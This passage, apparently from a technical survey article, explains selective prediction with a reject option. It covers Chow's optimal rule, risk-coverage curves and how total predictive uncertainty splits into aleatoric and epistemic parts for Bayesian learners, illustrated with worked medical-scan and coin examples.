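# Selective prediction with a reject option based on total predictive uncertainty

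## Predicting with the option to abstain

Selective prediction is the area of machine learning that studies predictors that can decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when the evidence is weak, while a classifier with a reject option can leave some inputs unlabelled and pass them to a person, another model or further tests. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 set out the basic theory, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the idea to modern image classifiers.

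The usual reason to abstain is that a mistake does more harm than a delay. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the example of a diagnostic model that cannot determine whether a tumour is benign or malignant and flags the scan for a radiologist. This example is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions.

The input x is a scan, and the label y is the truth about the tumour. A classifier f maps scans to labels. A loss function assigns a number to each combination of prediction and truth. The simplest one, 0/1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The classifier's risk is its average loss over all the scans it will be used on, so under 0/1 loss the risk is the error rate.

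The posterior probability, p(y|x), is the probability of a label given the input. The conditional risk is the expected loss of a prediction at a given input. Suppose that 80% of the tumours whose scans look exactly like a given scan are malignant. Under 0/1 loss, the conditional risk of predicting "malignant" is then 0.2, the probability that the prediction is wrong. In general, the conditional risk of the best prediction under 0/1 loss is one minus the highest posterior probability. This need not hold for other losses. If a missed cancer has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, then on a scan with a 0.2 probability of malignancy, "benign" has an expected loss of 2 and "malignant" has one of 0.8, so "malignant" is the better prediction even though it is the less probable label.

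The second part is a selection rule g, which maps each scan to "answer" or "abstain". Geifman and El-Yaniv call the pair (f, g) a selective classifier. To abstain, or reject, is to give no prediction, and to defer is to abstain and pass the input to a person or another model. In practice, g mostly compares a confidence score with a threshold. For a neural network, the score that takes the least computation is the highest class probability in its output, known as softmax response. The classifier and the rule can be trained separately. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought joint training would probably work best, but they took a trained classifier and added only the rule.

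### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. The ten invented scans below are sorted from the most confident prediction to the least. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the classifier answers that scan and every scan above it.

| Scan | Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
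|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.91 | right | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.86 | wrong | 50% | 1 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 1 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 1 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.67 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 2/8 = 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 90% | 2 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.53 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 3/10 = 0.300 |

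Plotting the fourth and sixth columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. The right-hand end of the curve shows the classifier without a reject option, with an error rate of 30%. A confidence threshold of 0.90 reduces coverage to 40% and eliminates the errors. The curve need not rise steadily, and here it drops between 50% and 70% coverage because the confident mistake on scan 5 becomes a smaller share of the accepted predictions as correct ones are added.

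The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number. With ten points, it is roughly the mean of the last column, 0.128. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets it as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. A lower AURC is better, but what counts as low depends on the classifier. If the same three mistakes were at the bottom of the list, the area would be 0.065, and if the scans were in random order, it would average 0.300. On a scale from 0 for the ranking with the mistakes last to 1 for random order, the ranking in the table scores 0.27.

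The curve depends only on how the scans are ranked by confidence. Halving every confidence in the table would change the thresholds but not the coverages or risks. This is why Geifman and El-Yaniv could use softmax response without deciding whether a network's outputs are probabilities. However, a user who wants to set the threshold from a stated cost needs the confidence values themselves to be accurate.

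### Three ways to pose the problem

The curve offers many operating points, and something has to pick one. There are three standard ways to do it.

Chow assigned a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller fixed loss to an abstention, with the aim of minimizing the expected total loss. Chow's rule is to abstain exactly when the conditional risk exceeds the loss for abstaining. If referring a scan to a radiologist has a loss of 0.25, the classifier answers when one minus its confidence is at most 0.25, which is true of the first six scans in the table. It makes one error and refers four scans, for a total loss of 2.0, compared with 3.0 for answering every scan.

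Often nobody can set a cost for abstaining. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and abstentions may come in different physical units, and Geifman and El-Yaniv ask the reader to try setting a cost for an autopilot that disengages and hands the car back to its driver. A hospital might instead fix a target risk and maximize coverage within it. If at most 20% of the answered scans may be errors, the highest coverage in the table is 70%. If a radiologist has time for only one scan in ten, the target coverage is 90%, and the aim is the lowest selective risk at that coverage or above, here 0.222. Franc and colleagues call the problem with a target risk the bounded-improvement model and the one with a target coverage the bounded-coverage model. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the latter "bounded-abstention".

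For a long time, only the first of the three problems had a proven solution for when the probabilities are known. Franc and colleagues proved that all three have a solution of the same form: the rule makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss, answers if its conditional risk is below a threshold, and abstains if it is above. The problems differ in where the threshold falls and in what to do with inputs exactly on it, where the rule may have to choose at random to hit the target. A good estimate of the conditional risk therefore serves all three users. The dispute is about whether a model learned from limited data can supply one, and whether conditional risk is the right thing to threshold once it has to be estimated.

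### Known and unknown coins

A learned model does not have the true posterior probabilities. It has estimates, and these can be uncertain for two quite different reasons.

If a coin has landed heads in 70% of many thousands of tosses, the best prediction for the next toss is heads, which fails with probability 0.3. More tosses will not reduce this probability of error. It is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, the part of the expected loss that would remain even if we knew the true label probabilities.

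A second coin, not yet tossed, is equally likely to favour heads 70–30 or tails 70–30. Either guess about the next toss fails with probability 0.5. Someone who knew which way the coin leans would fail with probability 0.3, so 0.3 of the expected loss is aleatoric. The other 0.2 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true label probabilities and can be reduced with data. If the first toss comes up heads, the probability that the coin favours heads rises to 0.7. The best guess for the next toss is then heads, which fails with probability 0.42. The aleatoric part is still 0.3, and the epistemic part has dropped from 0.2 to 0.12.

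Total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It equals the conditional risk computed from the model's own predictive distribution, which is 0.3 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second, an untossed coin from the drawer. A third coin, known to be fair, also has a total of 0.5, all of it aleatoric. A rule that thresholds the total therefore treats the second and third coins alike.

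Total uncertainty does not distinguish uncertainty that more information could remove from uncertainty that it could not. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note that someone may be as unsure whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a tossed coin will show heads or tails, but a dictionary can resolve the uncertainty about the word. They grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who is forced to answer, and add that with a reject option, one no longer has to. Franc and Paplham (2025) build on this idea in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, where the predictor abstains only when epistemic uncertainty is large, meaning that the training data are insufficient for the given input. It would answer on the fair coin, where no predictor could do better, but could still abstain on the coin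 from the drawer.

### Measuring the two parts

A single network outputs one set of class probabilities per scan, and an output of 0.5 could mean either that the scan is ambiguous or that the network hasn't learned enough to classify it. To represent epistemic uncertainty, a model needs several candidate answers. An ensemble provides them by training the same network several times from different random starting points. Suppose four networks each give one scan a 0.5 probability of malignancy, while on another scan two give 0.95 and two give 0.05. Both scans have an average of 0.5 and the same total uncertainty. But on the first scan all four networks give the same uncertain output, while on the second each output is nearly certain and the outputs conflict, which suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer.

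The other, Bayesian way starts from a probability distribution over the network's parameters, updates it on the training data to obtain a posterior, and averages the predictions over that posterior. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the epistemic part of the uncertainty vanishes. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that the exact calculation is feasible only for the simplest networks, so practitioners approximate it, and an ensemble can count as a rough approximation.

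Researchers dispute, partly on conceptual grounds, whether the resulting split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty means what its labels suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition "a modeling convention" because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and its input features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but may separate completely once a second is added. Similarly, a radiologist who can order a biopsy may be able to reduce ambiguity that is irreducible for a classifier with only the scan. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and call the existing discussion incoherent, because researchers use two terms for more than two distinct quantities. They instead define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action, given a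 loss function and one's current beliefs. This quantity is the same as total uncertainty.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be inaccurate. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the targets from a known random process, so they could calculate the true value of both uncertainties for each input. They then tested how well 17 methods ranked the inputs by each one. The rank correlations with the true values (1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is no relation) were 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty but only 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. All the tasks were regression (predicting a number), so the figures may not carry over to classifiers. The epistemic figures also depend on how epistemic uncertainty is defined, because every method's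 estimate agreed better with the spread of plausible functions than with the expected excess loss, the study's main target.

For classifiers, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that a small ensemble limits the values the epistemic estimate can take. If five networks are each completely certain and choose between two labels, they can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the estimate has only three possible values. A looser form of this limit applies to nearly certain networks and ties the aleatoric and epistemic estimates together. In experiments on small image datasets, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% as the networks grew tenfold with the same training data. Some of that fall may reflect a real drop in epistemic uncertainty, since accuracy also improved. But the share rose again when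 networks were added to the ensemble, so it depends partly on the size of the ensemble and not just on the image.

The high correlation between the two estimates does not prove that the split has failed, though critics often cite it as proof. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the true parts may be correlated too, for instance when a classifier errs mostly on ambiguous inputs.

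A rule that needs only the total uncertainty avoids most of this. It is also easier to check, because the total can be compared with observed outcomes. Ordinary datasets have one label per input, which is enough to count errors but not to determine the true label probabilities, so we can't tell how much of a given loss was avoidable.

### The question

That comparison tests calibration, the agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. In the table, the average confidence is 0.80, and the classifier is right on 70% of the scans. Ten scans are too few to show overconfidence, but the same gap over ten thousand would. If the classifier were overconfident, a threshold derived from a stated cost would make it abstain on too few scans.

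If a model's total uncertainty is calibrated, under what conditions does a threshold on it give the best decision about when to answer? Those conditions could fail in several ways. Calibration describes averages over many scans, but the model has to decide whether to answer on each one. The radiologist may read some scans well and others poorly, so the expected loss from a referral would vary between scans. The hospital may also buy a new scanner, and the model's uncertainty may not be calibrated on its images.

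The evidence comes in several kinds. Proofs of optimality derive the best rule from assumptions about the probabilities. Statistical guarantees rely on weaker assumptions and bound the error rate on accepted inputs using a finite sample of labelled cases. Some benchmark experiments compare confidence scores on standard test sets, and others repeat the comparison under distribution shift, when the data differ from those used to train and tune the model. Tests on language models extend the problem to free text, where differently worded answers can all be right. Clinical studies apply a threshold to real patients and count the outcomes for cases on both sides of it.

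## The proof of Chow's reject rule when probabilities are known

Chow's rule began with machines that read print. Worn type and noisy electronics can make a 3 look like an 8, so a machine that has to name every character will get some wrong. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a loss to the consequences of each possible decision, and the best system has the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error and rejection rates depend on each other in an optimal system.

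### Deciding one input at a time

Take one input x with known posterior probabilities. Predicting the label ŷ has an expected loss of

Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(y, ŷ),

where ℓ(y, ŷ) is the loss from predicting ŷ when the truth is y. Write r(x) for the smallest of these sums, which is the conditional risk of the best prediction. Abstaining has a loss of c whatever the truth is. If g(x) is 1 when the classifier answers and 0 when it abstains, the average loss is

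mean over x of [g(x) r(x) + (1 − g(x)) c] = c + mean over x of [g(x) (r(x) − c)].

Only the last term depends on g. The choice at one input does not constrain the choice at another, so the average is lowest when each input contributes as little as possible. That means answering where r(x) is below c, abstaining where it is above c, and doing either where they are equal. The proof in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses the same step and holds for any loss function.

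The formula also shows that answering when the rule would abstain, or the reverse, adds |r(x) − c| to the expected loss at that input, so wrong decisions near the threshold add little. If c is 0.25, answering a scan with a conditional risk of 0.27 adds only 0.02, but answering one with a risk of 0.60 adds 0.35.

Under 0/1 loss, r(x) is one minus the highest posterior, so the rule is to answer when the highest posterior is at least 1 − c. Physicists have derived the same threshold for a different problem. An experimenter who has to tell which of two quantum states a system is in may discard inconclusive measurements. In *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, Combes and Ferrie (2015) assigned a fixed loss to each discarded measurement, then chose the option with the smallest expected loss (report state 1, report state 2, or discard). They also noted that when discarding carries no loss,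 discarding all the data is optimal. A reject option is therefore a well-posed problem only if it comes with a stated loss for rejecting or a limit on rejections.

The useful range of c also has an upper limit. With K classes, the posteriors sum to 1, so the highest is at least 1/K and the conditional risk is at most 1 − 1/K. If c is at or above this value, abstaining can never beat the best guess. The limit is 0.5 for two classes, as *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) notes, and 0.9 for the ten digits. A digit reader with c = 0.7 should therefore accept its top label even at a probability of 0.35, because the expected loss of 0.65 is lower than the loss from rejecting. Many papers avoid this case by assuming that c is below 0.5, so that the classifier answers only when it is more likely right than wrong.

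### Trading errors for rejections

Chow's second paper is about the effect of changing the threshold. Let t be the threshold on the conditional risk, R the share of inputs rejected, and E the share of all inputs that the classifier answers wrongly. R is one minus the coverage, and E is the selective risk multiplied by the coverage.

Now lower t slightly. The inputs that move from "answer" to "abstain" are those with a conditional risk almost exactly equal to t. If they make up a share dR of all inputs, then a fraction t of them would have been errors, so

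dE = −t dR.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote the rejection and error rates as integrals. The relation between the rates follows by differentiation. Let f(w) be the density of the highest posterior w. The rejection rate is the integral of f(w) from its lowest possible value up to 1 − t, and the error rate is the integral of (1 − w) f(w) from 1 − t up to 1. Raising t by dt lowers the rejection rate by f(1 − t) dt and raises the error rate by t f(1 − t) dt.

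So t is the rate at which further rejections prevent errors. At a threshold of 0.25, the next hundred rejections prevent about 25 errors, and at a threshold of 0.05 they prevent about five. The first rejections prevent the most errors, and each further one prevents fewer. Chow's rule also follows from this relation. The total loss is E + cR, which changes by (c − t) dR, so rejecting more reduces the loss as long as t is above c and stops reducing it when t reaches c.

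Hellman and Raviv also derived a limit on the rejection rate R. Every rejected input has a conditional risk above the threshold t, so the rejected inputs alone would add at least tR to the error rate of a classifier that had to answer every input. If that classifier errs on 3% of inputs, a threshold of 0.25 can reject at most 12% of inputs.

When the rule uses the true posteriors and risk is measured over the whole population, selective risk can't fall as coverage rises, because each newly answered input is at least as risky as those already answered. The dip in the earlier table of ten scans could come from the small sample or from confidences that rank the scans imperfectly.

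The relation also makes it possible to estimate errors without labels. Suppose a character reader rejects 12% of its inputs at a threshold of 0.2 and 7% at a threshold of 0.3. The 5% that it answers only at the higher threshold have conditional risks between 0.2 and 0.3, so raising the threshold adds between 1 and 1.5 percentage points to the error rate. Counting rejections over a fine grid of thresholds, starting from zero, gives the whole error rate in the same way.

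Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of optimum error-reject functions*, used this to test the probability model itself. A model of how the characters arise implies a certain rejection rate at each threshold, which can be compared with the actual rate on unlabelled samples. Agreement is only partial evidence that the model is correct, because a model with the names of two classes swapped would reject exactly the same characters and mislabel the ones it accepted. They also found that the label-free error estimate was too low when they had to estimate the parameters of normal distributions from data. The method's performance depended on the number of samples relative to the number of dimensions.

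### Unequal costs

The derivation also works for losses other than 0/1 loss. In the earlier example, a missed disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If abstaining has a loss of 0.5 and p is the probability of disease, predicting "healthy" has an expected loss of 10p and predicting "ill" has an expected loss of 1 − p. Predicting "healthy" has a lower expected loss than abstaining when p is below 0.05, and predicting "ill" does when p is above 0.5. The rule abstains between those values.

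| Probability of disease | Highest probability | Expected loss of "healthy" | Expected loss of "ill" | Loss of abstaining | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | "healthy" |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.50 | abstain |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | abstain |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 5.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | "ill" |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | "ill" |

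The rule rejects a patient who is healthy with 94% probability but accepts a diagnosis of "ill" that is only 55% probable. No threshold on the highest probability could do this, because any threshold low enough to accept 0.55 also accepts 0.94. The threshold should apply to the expected loss, which the highest probability can replace only under 0/1 loss.

The upper limit on a useful c also changes. Without a reject option, the best answer switches from "healthy" to "ill" at p = 1/11, where both have an expected loss of 10/11. This is the largest conditional risk any patient can have under the best answer, so abstaining is worthwhile for some patients only if c is below about 0.91. Under 0/1 loss with two classes, the limit was 0.5.

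Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, studied a version in which correct classifications also bring benefits. The rule classifies a case as negative if the classifier's score is below a lower threshold, classifies it as positive if the score is above an upper threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Tortorella tested seven sets of costs, each with a rejection cost of 12.5, on a dataset of 768 women, 268 of whom had diabetes. In four of the seven sets, rejecting was never worthwhile.

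Two of the sets show why. Both give a benefit of 50 for detecting diabetes and 25 for recognizing a healthy patient. In the first, the penalty is 50 for a miss and 25 for a false alarm. The hardest patient to classify then has a diabetes probability of one third, and either answer has an expected value of 0, which is better than rejecting and losing 12.5. In the second, both penalties are doubled, so the expected value for the same patient drops to about −16.7 and rejecting is better. With this second set, the reject option raised the average value per patient on the test data from 9.2 to 16.1. With penalties of 400 and 200, the two thresholds moved apart to 0.10 and 0.90, and the classifier rejected 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones.

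### One strategy for three problems

Franc and colleagues showed that, for any loss function, a threshold on conditional risk also solves the target-coverage and target-risk problems. They knew of no earlier formal definition of the target-coverage problem, but Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, credit Chow's 1957 paper with solving it for the error rate, under an unstated assumption that rules out ties at the threshold.

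An exchange argument is enough to find the optimal rule for a target coverage. Suppose a rule answers some scans with a conditional risk of 0.4 and rejects equally many with a risk of 0.2. Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the selective risk, so the rule was not optimal. The optimal rule therefore answers the least risky inputs first and stops when it reaches the target.

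A target risk limits the average conditional risk of the answered inputs. Answering inputs with risk below the target therefore leaves room to answer some with risk above it. The best rule answers every input below the target, then adds the remaining inputs from least to most risky until the average reaches the target. The threshold therefore usually lies above the target risk, sometimes far above it.

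Suppose that 60% of scans have a conditional risk of 0.05, 20% have 0.20 and 20% have 0.40. With a target risk of 0.10, the safest group is 0.05 below the target and contributes slack of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Answering the middle group uses 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 of this slack. The remaining 0.01 is enough to answer one sixth of the riskiest group, whose scans exceed the target by 0.30. The table compares this solution with those for a fixed cost of 0.25 and a target coverage of 90%.

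| Problem | Threshold on conditional risk | Riskiest group answered | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost 0.25 | 0.25 | none | 80% | 0.088 |
| Target risk 0.10 | 0.40 | one sixth | 83% | 0.100 |
| Target coverage 90% | 0.40 | one half | 90% | 0.122 |

The classifier randomises within the riskiest group. Answering all the scans in this group would exceed the target risk, while answering none would leave coverage at 80%. The scans all have the same conditional risk, so it doesn't matter which ones are answered, and answering the right fraction at random meets the target exactly. Randomisation is unnecessary when abstaining has a fixed cost, because answering and abstaining then have the same expected loss at the threshold. It is also unnecessary when conditional risk varies continuously across inputs, because the share of inputs exactly at the threshold is then zero.

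Choosing a target coverage also implies a loss for each rejection. In this example, a hospital that requires 90% coverage is acting as if a referral had a loss of 0.40, whether or not its staff would agree with that figure. If that loss seems too high, the target coverage is too high as well.

The three problems differ in what the user must know to set the threshold. If the cost of abstaining is fixed, the threshold equals that cost. For a target coverage, the user needs the distribution of conditional risk over the inputs, which Shekhar and colleagues estimated from unlabelled data after fitting the probabilities. They left a safety margin to keep the abstention rate below its limit with high probability. The formula in their proof gives a margin of about 28 percentage points for 10,000 unlabelled inputs and about 3 for a million, so it is very cautious at ordinary sample sizes. For a target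 risk, the user needs the actual values of the conditional risks. A ranking is enough only if labelled data are available to measure the errors.

Franc and colleagues also proved that for any fixed classifier, even one that is not the best possible, the best selection rule thresholds the conditional risk of that classifier's predictions. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) recounts an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that thresholding confidence is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible. The two results are consistent because confidence is the classifier's own estimate, while the theorem concerns the true probability of error. A poor classifier can therefore have a good reject rule if that probability comes from another source.

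### Only the side of the threshold matters

Chow's rule uses very little of the information in a posterior. If c is 0.2, a classifier answers "malignant" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues used this fact in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) to learn a reject rule without estimating probabilities. They followed a principle of Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, that with limited information one shouldn't solve a more general problem as a step toward solving a specific one.

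With two classes and c = 0.2, their method needs two ordinary classifiers. The strict one outputs "malignant" only if the probability of malignancy is above 0.8, and the lenient one does so if it is above 0.2. The final answer is "malignant" if the strict classifier outputs "malignant", and "benign" if the lenient one outputs "benign". Otherwise, the system abstains. Weighting the two kinds of error unequally during training produces these cut-offs. If a false "malignant" is weighted four times as heavily as a missed malignancy, the best classifier outputs "malignant" only when its probability exceeds 0.8.

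For more than two classes, the method trains one strict classifier per label and abstains if none of them accepts the input. When c is below 0.5, at most one label can have a probability above 1 − c, so the ideal classifiers never conflict. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that training losses from which probabilities cannot be recovered sometimes helped, for example when some training labels were wrong. But because training depends on the cost of abstaining, a hospital that changed its referral cost would have to retrain the model. With good probability estimates, it would only have to move a threshold.

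The same approach works for predicting numbers. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the mean of the possible outcomes, and its conditional risk is their variance. If a model predicts tumour diameters from scans and abstaining has a loss of 4 square millimetres, the model should abstain when the standard deviation of the diameter, given the scan, exceeds 2 millimetres. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, proved this rule and trained a second model to decide directly whether to accept or reject each input. Their training loss penalizes accepting an input in proportion to the squared error of its prediction, and rejecting it in proportion to the loss from abstaining. Under suitable conditions, minimizing this training loss gives the same decisions as a threshold on the true variance, although the second model never estimates the variance. A practical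 hazard is that predictions early in training can be so poor that rejecting every input gives the lowest loss.

### What the proof assumes

The rule is optimal only for the loss function in the proof. Under 0/1 loss, an optimal letter classifier may never output a rare letter that looks so much like a common one that its posterior probability never reaches 1 − c. Changing this requires a larger loss for misclassifying the rare letter. The proof also assumes that losses add up case by case, which excludes a radiologist who becomes less accurate as referrals accumulate. It uses the same loss c for every abstention, although the loss from deferring may vary with the input.

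The proof's larger assumption is that the posteriors are known for the population on which the classifier will be used. Hanczar and Dougherty (2008), in *Classification with reject option in gene expression data*, observe that this is rarely true in practice, and errors in estimated posteriors can make the rule suboptimal.

Known posteriors leave no epistemic uncertainty, so total and aleatoric uncertainty are equal for every input. The same threshold on either one gives identical decisions, and the proof therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A predictor that abstained only because of epistemic uncertainty would answer every input, and its expected loss would be higher than that of Chow's rule if some inputs had a conditional risk above c. Comparing the three rules when there is epistemic uncertainty requires a predictor that has seen only a limited amount of data.

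## The optimal rule for a model learned from limited data

A learner with limited data cannot apply Chow's rule directly, because the conditional risk r(x) is unknown. Bayesian statistics provides a replacement, and the proof is almost the same. Franc and Paplham call the result the Bayesian reject-option predictor. They present it as established theory before introducing their own rule, which thresholds the expected regret.

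### Chow's proof with unknown probabilities

Suppose that one of a family of candidate models is true, and that each candidate θ assigns label probabilities p(y|x, θ) to every input. As before, the training data D turn an initial distribution over the candidates, the prior, into a posterior p(θ|D). If the inputs alone carry no information about θ, the predictive distribution is the posterior average of the candidates' probabilities:

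p(y|x, D) = mean over p(θ|D) of p(y|x, θ).

The aim is to minimize the average loss over everything the learner does not know in advance: which candidate is true, which training set it gets, which input comes next and what the label is. Take one training set and one input. The loss from answering depends on θ only through the label, so the expected loss of predicting ŷ is

Σ_y p(y|x, D) ℓ(y, ŷ).

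Write T(x, D) for the smallest of these sums. If abstaining has a loss of c, the average loss is

mean over x and D of [g(x, D) T(x, D) + (1 − g(x, D)) c].

This is the earlier expression with the total uncertainty T in place of r, and the rest of the proof is the same. The best rule answers where T is at most c and abstains otherwise. T needs no extra penalty for scarce data because averaging over the candidates already includes one.

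In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) reaches the same rule from general decision theory, where abstaining is one more action. An agent that acts once and wants the best average result needs nothing from the data beyond the predictive distribution.

The plug-in rule is a common shortcut that skips the averaging. Maximum-likelihood training picks the single candidate that fits the data best, and the rule thresholds that candidate's conditional risk. After the earlier coin of unknown leaning lands heads on its first toss, the best-fitting candidate favours heads 70–30, so the plug-in risk of guessing heads again is 0.3. T is 0.42 because it also includes the epistemic part. If abstaining has a loss of 0.35, the plug-in rule answers and the Bayesian rule abstains.

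### Formulas for the split

If the learner knew θ, it could switch to the best prediction for that θ. A(x, D) is the expected loss after the switch, averaged over the posterior, and E(x, D) is the expected reduction in loss, so T = A + E. The reduction cannot be negative, because the learner could always keep its original prediction. A rule that used A in place of T would therefore answer some inputs that it should reject, but would never reject an input that it should answer.

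The table gives the three quantities for three losses. p̄ is the predictive distribution, p_θ is one candidate's distribution, and "mean" is the average over the posterior. Log loss applies when the prediction is a set of probabilities, and equals minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

| Loss | Best prediction | Total T | Aleatoric A | Epistemic E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
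| 0/1 | most probable label under p̄ | 1 − max p̄ | 1 − mean of max p_θ | mean of max p_θ − max p̄ |
| Squared | average outcome under p̄ | variance of p̄ | mean of the variances of p_θ | variance of the averages of p_θ |
| Log | p̄ | H(p̄) | mean of H(p_θ) | mean of KL(p_θ ‖ p̄) |

H is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ p̄), is the extra log loss from forecasting p̄ when p_θ is true. Researchers used the measures in the squared and log rows before anyone connected them to a reject option. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) and *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) independently derived such measures from one construction. It works for any proper scoring rule, meaning a loss under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting honest probabilities.

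In Franc and Paplham's running example, the task is to predict a number y from a number x under squared loss. The true relation is a straight line with unknown slope and intercept, plus noise with known variance v(x) = 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². Total uncertainty is v(x) plus the posterior variance of the line's height at x. At x = 0 the noise variance alone is 2.66, so if abstaining has a loss of 2, the predictor should abstain there however much data it has.

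At x = −8 the noise variance is only 0.1, but the training inputs cluster around 0, so the height of the line there depends heavily on the slope. If the prior variance of the slope is 1, ten training points reduce it to roughly 0.2. Uncertainty about the slope then adds about 0.2 × 8² ≈ 13 to T, so the predictor should abstain. With a thousand points, it adds only about 0.2, and the predictor should answer.

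### Two inputs with the same total

For example, an ensemble of two networks can be treated as two equally probable candidates. Both might give input 1 a 0.7 probability of malignancy, while for input 2 one gives 1.0 and the other 0.4. The average is 0.7 for both inputs, so in each case the prediction is "malignant" and the total uncertainty under 0/1 loss is 0.3.

On input 1, knowing which network is right would not improve the prediction, so the whole 0.3 is aleatoric. On input 2, the best prediction depends on which network is right. If the first is right, "malignant" is never wrong. If the second is right, "benign" is better and is wrong with probability 0.4. The aleatoric part is the average of 0 and 0.4, which is 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 is epistemic. Under log loss, the total is again equal on the two inputs, at 0.88 bits, and the epistemic part is 0 on input 1 and 0.40 bits on input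 2.

For a one-time decision with a fixed loss for abstaining, it makes no difference that the networks disagree on input 2, although many people would trust that prediction less because of it. Answering "malignant" on input 2 is wrong with probability 0 or 0.6, depending on which network is right, and this averages to 0.3, the same as on input 1. The predictor should therefore answer both inputs if abstaining has a loss of 0.35 and reject both if the loss is 0.25. A threshold of 0.05 on the epistemic part would answer input 1 and reject input 2 in both cases. This adds 0.05 to the expected loss, on input 2 when abstaining has a loss of 0.35 and on input 1 when it has a loss of 0.25.

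Under 0/1 loss, the epistemic part E is zero whenever the candidates agree on the most probable label, however much their probabilities differ (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*). This is because E is the value of information to a predictor that has to answer. If two networks give 0.95 and 0.65 for "malignant", learning which one is right would not change the label, so E is zero. It could still change the decision whether to abstain. If abstaining has a loss of 0.3, the predictor should answer, because T is 0.2. But if the second network were known to be right, the expected loss from answering would be 0.35 and the predictor should abstain.

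### Ranking inputs without a stated cost

When no cost is stated, researchers often judge an uncertainty score by the whole curve of loss against coverage. By Proposition 1 of Hofman and colleagues, ordering the inputs from lowest to highest expected loss minimizes the expected area under this curve. With 0/1 loss, this area is the AURC.

For n test inputs, the area is roughly the average of n selective risks: the loss on the first input, the mean loss on the first two, and so on. The input in position j enters every mean from the j-th onward, with weight 1/k in the mean of k inputs. Its total weight is therefore

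w_j = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n.

These weights fall as j grows, so the sum is smallest when the smallest losses get the largest weights. With three inputs, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. If the expected losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the best order gives an area of 0.16 and the reverse order gives 0.31.

The earlier exchange argument for a target coverage proves slightly more: this ordering is best at every coverage, not just on average.

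The learner does not know the true expected losses, so it should rank predictions by total uncertainty, which is its own estimate of each loss, averaged over the posterior. Hofman and colleagues add that the posterior must be reasonably faithful, because a poor approximation makes the ranking less reliable. They also note that researchers often use these curves to evaluate aleatoric and epistemic scores, a practice they call "somewhat questionable" because neither score is meant for selective prediction.

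### The measure has to match the loss

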